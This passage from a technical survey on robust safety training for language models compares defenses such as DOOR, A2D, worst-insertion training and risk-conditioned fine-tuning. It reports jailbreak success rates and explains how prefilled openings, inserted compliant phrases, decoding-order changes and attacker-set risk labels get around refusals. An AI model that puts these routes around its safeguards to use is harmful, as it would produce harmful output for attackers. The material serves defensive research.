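where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term is recovery training. The second falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely than under the reference policy, and it levels off once that answer is rare, so training does not keep damaging the model to push it down further.

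Zhao and colleagues designed DOOR as an alternative to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. DPO mainly widens the gap between the two. Let a and b be the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer. The strength of DPO's push toward the refusal is then proportional to

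b^β / (a^β + b^β)

DPO's weight on the refusal starts at 0.5. With β = 0.5, it drops to 0.2 once the refusal is four times as likely as at the start and the harmful answer a quarter as likely. The training signal for the refusal can therefore weaken before the refusal has become reliable. In DOOR, this weight stays at 1. A weighted version of DOOR also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for switching to a refusal, such as "cannot".

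The attack success rates for Llama-3-8B include a comparison with representation rerouting, an earlier method that changes the model's internal representations to block harmful output:

| Training | Fixed opening | Optimized suffix | Multi-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| Recovery training | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
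| Weighted DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 21.3% |

Multi-turn attacks lead up to the harmful request over several messages, changing the prompt instead of the decoder. Training on harmful openings does little against them. Zhao and colleagues think this may be because the training data contained no long conversations.

Weighted DOOR has the lowest attack success rate for fixed openings, but a max-min trainer would choose representation rerouting because its worst result is 33.8%, compared with 44.7% for Weighted DOOR. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the rerouted model was a published one trained by other researchers on their own data. It still shows that the method that does best against the attack it was trained for may not have the best worst-case result.

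### Models that write in any order

The models discussed so far write from left to right, so a partial output is always the beginning of a response. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, called masks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, and the decoder makes some of these predictions permanent. The decoder therefore chooses the order, and a partial output can have any combination of positions filled in. A given 100-token response has 100 possible partial outputs when written from left to right, but about 10³⁰ when its positions can be filled in any order.

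In a diffusion language model, text at the end of the response can influence the beginning. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed a short compliant phrase at various positions in the response before the model filled in the rest. LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the harmful requests without the phrase, 93.9% with it at the start, and 29.7% with it three quarters of the way through. For Dream, a similar model, the figures were 1.9%, 74.1% and 5.1%.

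Wang and colleagues also found that the decoder often discards refusal words the model predicts. These words appeared among LLaDA's predictions in 98% of its unsafe answers, but the decoder kept them in only 4.1%. Their fix is a decoder that keeps refusal words when they appear early and persist. It reduces attack success without any training but, like the checks of Zhang and colleagues, protects only people who use it.

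*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), short for "any-order, any-step defense", changes the model itself. For each harmful answer, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 1, masks each token with that probability, and trains the model to predict the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a text stops, at every masked position. On safe answers, the model learns to restore the original tokens. After training, a harmful context should lead the model to fill the remaining blanks with end-of-sequence tokens, wherever they are. Jeung and colleagues chose this token because models already use it often, including as padding. Other tokens protected nearly as well but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.2% to between 55% and 61%.

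On LLaDA, the training cut the success rate of attacks that fix the opening of the response from 69.6% to 1.9%, and of attacks that supply a harmful text with blanks to fill in from 82.9% to 1.3%. Attacks that disguise the request still succeeded more often than these. Their success rate fell from 77.5% to 12.3% when a second model kept rewriting the request, and from 56.5% to 16.7% when the attack hid the request inside another task (from 58.3% to 22.1% on the related model LLaDA-1.5). A good disguise makes harmful text harder to recognize, so this pattern fits the training, which teaches the model to react to recognizably harmful text wherever it appears.

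Jeung and colleagues repeated the tests with five decoding orders. The confidence order first fills the position where the model's top prediction has the highest probability, and the entropy order the position where its whole distribution is most concentrated. These are the success rates on LLaDA:

| Decoding order | Rewritten requests, before | After A2D | Text with blanks, before | After A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
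| Left to right | 71.3% | 22.5% | 81.3% | 1.3% |
| Right to left | 76.9% | 8.8% | 79.4% | 0.6% |
| Confidence | 76.3% | 12.5% | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| Entropy | 75.0% | 9.4% | 84.4% | 0.6% |
| Random | 73.1% | 18.1% | 76.9% | 1.3% |

A2D improved safety under every decoding order, which is the best evidence so far that one round of training can cover a family of decoders. But the order matters more after training than before. Before A2D, attacks using rewritten requests succeeded between 71.3% and 76.9% of the time, depending on the order. After A2D, they succeeded between 8.8% and 22.5% of the time, and the order that had been worst for safety became the best. The main results use the confidence order, so an attacker who can switch to left-to-right decoding succeeds almost twice as often as those results suggest.

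A low attack success rate doesn't always indicate safety. Before A2D, rewritten requests succeeded against Dream only 0.6% of the time under right-to-left decoding, because the model produced mostly end markers and hardly any text. A2D trains the model to refuse by producing the end marker. All five decoding orders leave that token available, but a decoder that excludes it would force the model to use its second choice, which A2D does not train to be safe.

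A2D's effect on harmless requests is unclear. Jeung and colleagues tested models on the 70 longest prompts from a collection of requests that sound harmful but are not. LLaDA answered 55.7% of them before A2D and 47.1% after, while LLaDA-1.5's rate rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Each change is six prompts, so both could be due to chance. Dream answered only 14.3% before and 12.9% after.

### Random partial outputs and the worst one

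Recovery training and A2D both average over random partial outputs instead of searching for the one from which the model does worst, so neither solves the game at each token. In Qi and colleagues' recipe, each opening length from 1 to 100 makes up 0.5% of the safety examples. A model that failed completely at five of those lengths would fail on only 2.5% of the examples, but an attacker who found one of the five would succeed every time.

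For A2D the gap between the average and the worst case could be much larger. With a masking rate drawn evenly between 0 and 1, every number of masked tokens is equally likely. A particular pattern with m of L positions masked therefore comes up with probability

1 / ( (L + 1) · C(L, m) )

where C(L, m) is the number of ways to choose m positions out of L. For 100 tokens with half of them masked, this is about 10⁻³¹. Training will never see most patterns, so safety on them depends on how well the model generalizes from the others. The results for the five orders suggest that it generalizes well, but five fixed orders are not a search.

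Lyu and colleagues come closest to searching for the worst partial output. They create 32 partial outputs per request, each by inserting 50 tokens of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal. For each one, they compare how likely the model is to continue the harmful text with how likely it is to give any of four refusals. They then train the model to return to its refusal from the partial output where the harmful continuation is most likely relative to the refusals. This is a max-min objective over a small random set that changes from example to example.

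They compared this worst-insertion training with recovery training on openings only. With 100 harmful tokens in the test, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Openings only | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Worst insertion | 21.2% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Openings only | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Worst insertion | 23.1% | 10.4% |
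| Gemma 2 9B | Openings only | 22.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Worst insertion | 29.2% | 6.6% |

Training on harmful openings transfers poorly to harmful text that appears later, even though the response began with a refusal. Worst-insertion training lowers the higher of the two rates for both Llama models, from 34.3% to 21.2% and from 35.3% to 23.1%. For Gemma, it raises that rate from 24.8% to 29.2% because the model gets worse at recovering from harmful openings. Random insertion points rarely fall at the start of a refusal, so the search probably missed the openings that mattered most for this model.

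How much the search contributes is also uncertain. The comparison method never trains on harmful text inside a refusal, so the improvement there may come simply from covering later positions. Picking one of the 32 at random might have worked nearly as well.

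## Averaging over procedures or telling the model which one applies

A trainer who finds the worst case too pessimistic has two other options. He can give each procedure T a weight w_T and maximize the average value:

maximize over π:  Σ_T w_T · V(T_π) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Instead of averaging over procedures, which works only if the weights on the procedures are roughly right, the trainer can add a label c for the procedure and train π(y|x, c) to do well under the one indicated. This works only if whoever runs the model sets the label truthfully.

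The three policies from the earlier example show how much these assumptions matter. If attackers account for a share a of use, the average of helpfulness to users and safety under attack is 0.8 − 0.5a for the permissive policy, 0.5 for the moderate one and 0.1 + 0.7a for the strict one. The permissive policy is best up to a = 58%, and the strict one is best above that. The moderate policy, which a max-min trainer would choose, is never the best. When attackers account for 5% of use, the permissive policy averages 0.775, although its safety under attack is still 0.3. The attackers' share may also rise once people learn that the model is easy to attack.

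With truthful labels, the model could score 0.8 either way, like a trainer who moves second. But an attacker will claim to be an ordinary user and get the permissive policy, which leaves safety at 0.3, below the 0.5 that the moderate policy guarantees. An opponent who can set the label will always pick the one that selects the weakest policy, so a labeled model's worst case is never better than that of the best single policy.

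### An average over every number of attempts

One average over procedures has a very simple form. Let p be the chance that a single response to a problem is correct, so that pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. Multiplying this by 1/k and adding up over all k gives

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

which is also the slope of log p. In terms of gradients, which give the direction and rate of change with respect to the model's weights,

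∇ log p = Σ_{k=1}^∞ (1/k) · ∇ pass@k

Maximizing the logarithm of the success probability trains for every number of attempts k at once, with weight 1/k on each, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the k = 1 term.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* turns this identity into a training method, MaxRL. For each problem the method draws N responses, of which K are correct. Ordinary training adds up the directions that would make each correct response more probable and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead. The average direction over correct responses is exactly ∇ log p, and the K correct draws are a fair sample of them. If no draw is correct, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N, the problem contributes nothing. The expected update is then

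(1 − (1 − p)^N) · ∇ log p = Σ_{k=1}^N (1/k) · ∇ pass@k

More draws only reduce noise in ordinary training, but here they also bring larger values of k into the average. With N = 16 and the weights scaled to sum to one, pass@1 gets 30% of the weight and pass@16 gets less than 2%. The practical version also subtracts the average direction over all N responses to reduce noise, and its sum stops at N − 1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same result and adds that the method approaches log p only as the number of draws grows.

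The table compares how strongly different methods reward a small increase in p. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which gives a multiplier of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Chance of a correct response | Ordinary training | GRPO | Pass@16 alone | MaxRL, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.1 |
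| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

MaxRL favors hard problems but, unlike training for pass@16 alone, still trains on the easy ones. GRPO also gives hard problems large multipliers, but it gives equally large ones to problems that the model almost always solves.

### MaxRL against GRPO

The largest tests trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL had similar or better pass@1 than GRPO. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's before training in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result, which is the basis for the headline claim of up to 20 times better efficiency at test time.

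That ratio can make a small difference look large because pass@k curves flatten as k grows. If one model solves 60% of problems with 100 draws and 61% with 1,000, another model that solves 61% with 100 draws is ten times as efficient but only one point better at 100 draws. The ratio also assumes a perfect verifier, which most everyday requests lack.

Smaller experiments suggest that MaxRL helps most when correct responses are rare or training is long. On a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 draws per maze beat RLOO, a standard policy-gradient method, with 128. On grade-school math problems, a model with 360 million parameters trained for up to 50 epochs on the same data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30. Only MaxRL consistently improved pass@k over the starting model. A developer with a short training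 run might therefore see no benefit at pass@1.

In a later comparison, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) found that MaxRL had a slightly lower pass@1 in mathematics than ordinary policy-gradient training (23.99% versus 24.81%) but a higher pass@32. One would expect this tradeoff from an average that gives some weight to larger k.

### Choosing the weights

The weights 1/k come from the logarithm, not from evidence about how people use models. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) generalizes them by replacing the multiplier 1/p with p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives MaxRL. Setting γ = 2 gives every pass@k up to N the same weight, which would suit a developer who thinks all these values of k are equally likely.

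But the weights that match real use may not be the best ones for training. Suppose one response out of 16 is correct. MaxRL moves the model by the full average direction of the correct responses, which here is the direction of that one response. Ordinary training would take a step one sixteenth as large as MaxRL's. With γ = 2, the step would be 8.5 times as large as MaxRL's, so one lucky response can dominate the update. Zheng shows theoretically that MaxRL's weights are not optimal in general. The best γ depends on how noisy these updates are, on the measure the developer cares about, and on how easily training can change the success rate on each problem.

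A developer who does have usage records can use them to build an average over budgets. This requires a gradient for each budget, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) compares ways to estimate this gradient. Max@K is another name for the average reward under best-of-K. The paper's method, MaxPO, scores each response by the average maximum reward over groups of K responses that contain it, minus the average maximum over groups that don't. For four responses with rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and K = 2, the scores are −0.13, −0.13, 0 and 0.27. An earlier estimator, PKPO, scores a response only by its average improvement over the best of K − 1 others, which gives 0, 0.10, 0.23 and 0.43.

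Both estimators are correct on average, but the PKPO scores are never negative, so every batch pushes up the probability of even mediocre responses and the update is noisier. The MaxPO scores always sum to zero. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, MaxPO reduced the variance of the gradient by 77.4% on average. Compared with PKPO, it also improved pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.4% for that model and by 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A developer could combine the scores for every K below the number of draws in a weighted sum without drawing more responses, since they can all come from the same batch.

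### Rewards between right and wrong

MaxRL needs answers that are either right or wrong. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded rewards between 0 and 1 by treating each reward threshold τ as a separate pass mark. The resulting method, TailRL, maximizes the average of log P(r > τ) over all thresholds. Its gradient is the sum over k of 1/k times the gradient of the expected best-of-k reward.

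In practice, the responses whose rewards exceed a given threshold split one unit of credit equally. For the rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all four responses share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, three share the credit for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, and so on. Their total credits are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45. The best response therefore gets nine times as much credit as the worst, although its reward is 4.5 times as high.

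TailRL can match PKPO, a method designed for one sampling budget. In locating objects in images, TailRL equaled PKPO at best-of-1,024 and did much better on single predictions. In clicking on the right part of a screen, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed only four attempts to match RLOO's pass@1024.

The drawback was clearest on a task of rewriting computer programs to run faster. An incorrect program received a reward of 0, and a correct one received a reward equal to its speedup. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which was correct more than 98% of the time and gave a reward of about 1. TailRL produced riskier rewrites and fewer correct programs, but its average reward was 2.92, and its best program out of 1,024 ran 7.7 times faster on average. This is a good trade-off if someone tests the programs before using them. If wrong outputs cause harm, the average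 reward is a poor measure of whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

The same algebra works for harm. If a model answers a request harmfully with probability h, it stays safe under worst-of-k with probability (1 − h)^k. Summing these probabilities over all k with weights 1/k gives −log h, so every halving of the harm rate raises this average by the same amount, whether from 10% to 5% or from 0.010% to 0.005%. That seems a reasonable goal for a model that may face persistent attackers, but it would be hard to train for, because with 16 draws and a harm rate of 0.5%, 92% of batches contain no harmful answer to learn from. The experiments with MaxRL and its successors measured correct answers, accuracy or speed, so they give no direct evidence on whether such averages make models safer.

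### Training for one budget and using another

Averaging over procedures is most useful if a model trained for one number of draws does badly at others. Ousherovitch and Tewari measured this with their method, Compute Aligned Training, which multiplies the ordinary training signal by a number that depends on the procedure. For imitating correct answers, the multiplier is (p/p̃) · ∂p̃/∂p, where p̃ is the chance that the procedure delivers the correct answer. For pass@N, this is the weight that Chow and colleagues give to correct responses.

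For a problem with a 10% chance of a correct response, the multiplier is 0.85 when N = 4 but 0.008 when N = 64. A model trained for 64 draws therefore almost stops learning from a problem long before it can reliably solve that problem in one attempt.

For majority vote, Ousherovitch and Tewari treat an answer as the winner if it gets at least k of N votes. In reinforcement learning the multiplier is then

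N · C(N−1, k−1) · p^(k−1) · (1 − p)^(N−k)

where C(N−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 votes from N − 1. With 4 votes needed out of 16, this is 0.006 at p = 1%, 4.0 at 20% and 0.22 at 50%. Training thus concentrates on answers that are close to winning. The formula for pass@N is exact, but the one for majority vote leaves out the strength of rival answers.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, on the MATH benchmark. All versions began with the same two epochs of ordinary training. The results for pass@k, with standard errors, which measure the typical size of chance variation, were:

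| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8% ± 1.6 | 29.6% ± 2.0 | 46.3% ± 2.2 | 59.8% ± 2.2 |
| For N = 4 | 15.2% ± 1.6 | 30.5% ± 2.1 | 49.2% ± 2.2 | 63.8% ± 2.1 |
| For N = 16 | 14.5% ± 1.6 | 30.1% ± 2.1 | 50.9% ± 2.2 | 66.2% ± 2.1 |
| For N = 64 | 13.5% ± 1.5 | 28.5% ± 2.0 | 49.4% ± 2.2 | 67.6% ± 2.1 |

Training for N = 64 raised pass@64 by 7.8 points. That gain is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error would be about 3.0 points if the results in the table were independent. The 2.3-point loss at pass@1 is only about one standard error and could be chance, as could the 1.4-point difference at pass@64 between training for 16 draws and for 64. The models presumably answered the same problems, which would make these gaps somewhat more reliable than the standard errors suggest, and pass@1 does fall steadily as N rises. But the standard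 errors are about the size expected from 500 test problems alone, so they probably leave out differences between training runs.

If the table's figures are taken at face value, the best choice of training depends heavily on the weights. Suppose some users draw once and the rest draw 64 times. Training for 64 draws is best when up to 58% of users draw once, training for 16 is best from 58% to 77%, training for 4 from 77% to 87%, and ordinary training above 87%. These boundaries are rough because they depend on some of the uncertain gaps. Whatever the shares, a max-min trainer would choose ordinary training, which has the highest pass@1. A trainer minimizing the largest regret would train for 16 draws, which comes within 1.4 points of the best result in every column.

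With majority vote, matching the training budget to the test budget mattered less. The model trained for 16 votes had the highest accuracy at every budget from 1 to 64, rising from 22.4% to 26.2%, while the ordinarily trained model rose from 21.9% to 23.9%. The model trained for 64 votes reached only 24.9% at its own budget. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that this is because gradients become noisier when training for more votes, or because their vote threshold suited 16 votes better. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 to 2.0 points and the largest lead over ordinary training is 2.3 points, so none of the gaps is clearly more than chance.

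Their reinforcement learning results were similar. Training for pass@16 raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%, a gap of less than 1.5 standard errors. Experiments on generating proteins gave clearer results, and whether training for many draws helped or hurt a single draw depended on the task. In one task, training for best-of-8 raised the average reward of a single draw from 3.2 to 9.8, because ordinary training had converged on a mediocre type of protein. In another, it lowered the single-draw reward from 7.3 to 5.7.

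*ReMaRL* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in diffusion language models, where the budget is the number of times the system runs the model. It trains a small controller to decide which tokens to fill in and which to mask again. The controller trained for a given budget was generally the best at that budget, but controllers trained for other budgets could come close. InfAlign's check over N also found that gains carried over. For correctness, then, guessing the wrong budget usually loses a few points rather than the whole benefit. None of these tests measured safety, where an attacker could move from a few draws to thousands.

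### Giving the model a risk level

If the deployer knows the sampling budget, telling the model may work better than averaging over possible budgets. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) tested this with a small adapter that controls decoding. An adapter that received the number of parallel samples consistently did better than one trained without it. Training on a mixture of inference strategies also made the adapter more robust when conditions varied during testing. The two approaches can therefore be combined by telling the model what the deployer knows and averaging over the rest.

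Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to safety. Their label is not a procedure but a risk level α, the share of worst responses that the model should try to improve. Since CVaR at level 1/N covers any selection from N draws, a deployer who expects ten draws per request could set α to 0.1. Training solves

maximize over π:  E_α E_x [ CVaR_α( g(x, y; α) ) ],  where y is drawn from π(·|x, α)

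Here g is the reward minus the KL penalty, r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x, α) / π_ref(y|x) ). The objective still averages over risk levels, but the model receives α as input, so it doesn't have to compromise between them.

To compute CVaR, Liu and colleagues use the formula

CVaR_α(g) = max_η { η − (1/α) · E[ max(η − g, 0) ] }

The best η is the cutoff below which the worst share α of responses falls. A small network learns to predict it from the prompt and α, while the policy trains to improve responses below the cutoff. To adapt the policy to α, a second network blends five sets of small corrections to the policy's attention weights, in proportions that depend on α. In a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time.

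Training used five risk levels: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Liu and colleagues prove that at any level in between, the model falls short of the best possible value by at most

ε + 2Lh

where ε is the largest shortfall at the trained levels, h is the widest gap between neighboring levels, and L limits how fast values can change with α. The proof moves from the new level to a nearby trained one. The best possible value changes by at most Lh, the shortfall there is at most ε, and the model's own value changes by at most another Lh.

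The bound is too loose to be informative at the spacing they used. If D is the range of g, their formula gives an L of at least D divided by the lowest risk level, which is 10D. With h = 0.2, the term 2Lh is then at least 4D, but no policy can fall short by more than D. Reducing the term to a tenth of D would take about 160 risk levels. The theory also doesn't guarantee a small ε, since training may stop at a local optimum, so the evidence for the levels in between comes from experiments.

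Liu and colleagues tested models with 70 million, 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. The scores below are for the smallest model on the Safe-RLHF data. A separate model rates how harmful each response is, and higher scores are safer. Each column shows the average score of the worst fraction α of 64 responses per prompt. The conditioned model was not trained on any of the four values of α.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
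|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk level in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Trained for α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Blend of two fixed-level models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| Trained for α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

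The risk-conditioned model performs almost as well as the separately trained ones, and Liu and colleagues report comparable results for the larger models. Describing the risk level in the prompt worked much less well, even when they trained the model on such prompts. Blending the outputs of a cautious and a lax model also did worse, because a blend can't produce behavior that neither model shows. If both give a balanced answer only 1% of the time, an even blend gives it about 5% of the time.

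But the model trained only for α = 0.1 does almost as well at every level. It trails the conditioned model by at most 0.06, while scores vary by about 0.2 between training runs. The difference was larger in comparisons scored by a judge model, where the α = 0.1 model won only 41.5% at α = 0.2. The model trained for α = 0.9, by contrast, scores about 3 points lower at α = 0.2. These results favor worst-case training over both alternatives, because on these data training for the worst tenth of responses also covers milder cases, whereas training for the average does not cover the worst. However, the score measures only harm, so it would not fall if worst-case training made the model less useful. In a task of writing positive film reviews, the worst-case model trailed by more, scoring 0.79 at α = 0.8 compared with 0.90 for the conditioned model, although results there varied by 0.2 or more between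 runs.

### Who sets the label

If a deployer can lower the risk level for medical advice, someone else can raise it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that deployers restrict the allowed range, record each choice and keep other safety filters in place. A company can do this on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can set α to 0.9 and draw a thousand responses. If the conditioned model behaves at that setting like the one trained for α = 0.9, the score for its worst fifth of responses drops from about 8.5 to about 5.6. Developers who publish such a model should therefore judge its safety at the laxest setting rather than at the one they recommend.

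## What robust mechanism design offers

Mechanism design is the branch of economics about setting rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A government designs an auction without knowing what the bidders would pay, and a firm writes a contract without knowing everything an employee could do. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz's work on how economies allocate resources. Designers usually assign probabilities to whatever they don't know and pick the rules with the best average result. In robust mechanism design, they look for rules that give a good result whatever the unknown turns out to be.

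A trainer is in a similar position to the designer. The policy takes the place of the rules, and the unknown is the inference procedure that other people will apply. Among the economists who proved the main results, only Fudenberg and Liang write about AI, and they study an adviser rather than decoding. Applying the results to policies is therefore an analogy that the papers do not draw.

### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

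In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder's best bid depends on what she expects her rivals to bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 should bid just over $80 if she is sure her only rival will bid $80, and just over $30 if she is sure he will bid $30. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, she should bid $100 in both cases, so the seller doesn't need to know what she believes. Bidding more than $100 could only make her buy the painting for more than it is worth to her, and bidding less could only make her miss a chance to buy it for under $100.

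*An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from the economist Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint that game theory assumed too much shared knowledge, such as each player's estimate of the others' preferences. It adds that mechanisms that are optimal in theory are often too complicated to use, or too sensitive to details the designer will never know.

The main result of *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) concerns goals that a designer wants to reach whatever the participants believe. One sufficient condition for reaching such a goal is ex post incentive compatibility, which requires that honesty be each participant's best choice for every combination of the others' information, as long as the others are honest too. A participant's beliefs only change how much weight each combination gets, so they cannot make lying attractive.

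*Tutorial on Robust Auction Design* (Brooks and Du, 2021) gives a short proof that the ex post condition is also necessary in auctions and similar problems where the designer can set each participant's payment separately. A participant might be certain of everyone else's information, so the rules must make honesty her best choice whatever she is certain of. This requirement is the ex post condition. The condition is also necessary if the goal allows only one outcome in each case, but it may not be if several outcomes are acceptable.

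The same reasoning applies when users choose among procedures at random, in proportions the trainer doesn't know. The average value over any mixture is at least the lowest value over the individual procedures, so a trainer who guarantees a minimum value for each procedure guarantees it for every mixture. The trainer also doesn't need the same output under every procedure, since refusals in different words, for example, are all acceptable.

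Brooks and Du also describe a 2007 result by Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely about a seller who cares only about revenue. Under a technical condition on the bidders' values, no auction guarantees more than the best one that satisfies the ex post condition. The proof constructs one set of beliefs under which no auction earns more than that guarantee.

A trainer can check a policy in the same way. In the earlier example of a safe policy S and a gamble G, no mixture of the two earns more under worst-of-4 than the 0.3 that S always earns, so S has the best possible guarantee. In general, the trainer only needs to find one procedure, or one mixture of procedures, under which no policy earns more than the guarantee being checked.

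### Carroll's guarantee from sharing output

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies an employer who pays a worker according to output but cannot see the worker's actions. She knows some of the actions he could take, but he may have others, so she judges each contract by her payoff in the worst case over what those others might be. His pay cannot be negative, and no action has a negative cost to him.

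Suppose she gives him a share α of the output, and one known action yields 100 on average and costs him 25. That action is worth 100α − 25 to him. He will take a different one only if it is worth at least as much, so his average pay is at least 100α − 25 whatever he does. For every dollar he receives, she keeps (1 − α)/α dollars. She is therefore sure of

(1 − α)/α · (100α − 25) = (1 − α)(100 − 25/α)

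| Worker's share α | Employer's profit from the known action | Employer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 13.8 |

The guarantee peaks at 25, when α is 0.5. The worst unknown action then yields 50 at no cost. The worker receives 25, as much as he would gain from the known action, and the employer keeps the other 25. For a known action with average output E and cost c, the best share is √(c/E) and the guarantee is (√E − √c)².

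A bonus can guarantee the employer much less than an equal split, even if both pay the worker the same for the known action. Suppose the known action always yields 100, and the employer pays 50 whenever output reaches 60. The known action then pays the worker 50 under either contract. But he may have a free action that yields 60 half the time and nothing otherwise. Under the bonus, this action also gains him 25 on average, and it leaves the employer an average of only 5.

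Carroll proves that no contract of any shape guarantees more than the best linear one, unless the employer chooses contracts at random. The guarantee of any contract rests on an inequality that holds at every level of output:

employer's profit ≥ κ + λ · worker's pay, with λ > 0

The worker can secure a minimum payoff for himself, and the inequality then implies a minimum payoff for the employer. A linear contract makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so none of the employer's guarantee is lost in this step.

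This inequality is the part that carries over to policies. Suppose users and the developer both rate responses from 0 to 1, and the developer's rating of every response is at least the user's rating minus 0.1. Suppose also that a user rates a single draw 0.7 on average. He can always take a single draw, so he will switch to another procedure only if he rates its results at least 0.7 on average. The developer's average reward is then at least 0.6 under any procedure the user chooses.

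In practice, some answers will violate the inequality. For example, a harmful answer that some users rate 1 and the developer rates 0 falls short by 0.9. A selector with 100 draws can make such answers at most 100 times as likely. If they have probability 0.5% per draw, they will be selected at most half the time, and the guarantee falls to 0.15. If training cuts their probability to 0.005%, the guarantee falls only to about 0.596. A trainer who does not know how users will select can therefore look for responses that users like much more than the developer does, and make those rare.

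This does not help against an attacker, who likes exactly the responses the developer dislikes. Carroll similarly says that the model is unsuitable if the worker could gain a great deal from actions that hurt the employer, such as stealing all the output.

### Menus and random choices

The employer could also offer several contracts and let the worker pick one. Carroll proves that no such menu guarantees the employer more than the best single contract. Similarly, a labeled model guarantees no more than the best unlabeled model if an opponent can set the label.

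*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) proves that whenever an optimal linear contract gives the worker a positive share, the employer can raise her guarantee by choosing at random among several linear contracts.

Choosing randomly between policies can also raise the guarantee in the earlier example with three policies. Under attack, the moderate policy scores 0.5 for both helpfulness and safety. The permissive policy scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the strict policy scores 0.1 and 0.8. A developer who uses the permissive policy with probability 58% and the strict one otherwise gets an average of about 0.51 on both measures, slightly more than the 0.5 that the moderate policy guarantees.

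But this works only if nobody can choose a procedure after learning which policy they face. An attacker who can keep asking will eventually reach the permissive policy, where safety is 0.3. If the weights are published, the attacker can also inspect both policies directly.

### Making every selector act alike

Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, considers someone who hands over many decisions to an agent with unknown preferences. A school, for example, lets a teacher grade her students. It knows that she wants better students to get higher grades, but she may be lenient, harsh or fond of extremes. The max-min solution is a strict curve, where the school fixes how many students get each grade and the teacher only ranks them. Every type of teacher then ranks honestly, as the school would, and Frankel calls this aligned delegation.

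Giving the teacher more freedom over how many of each grade to assign would not improve the worst case. If the school cannot rule out extreme preferences, the teacher may be someone who would use that freedom without regard to performance, for instance by always giving as many A's as she can.

Frankel's 2011 draft calculates how much the curve achieves when performance is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ideal grade equals performance, and losses grow with the square of the error. With N students, the student ranked j-th from the bottom gets the grade j/(N + 1). A teacher who shared the school's preferences would improve on giving everyone 0.5, and the curve achieves (N − 1)/(N + 1) of that improvement, which is a third for two students, 80% for nine and 98% for 99. If the school knows that the teacher's only bias is to shift every grade by the same unknown amount, it can give the teacher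 more freedom by fixing only the class average.

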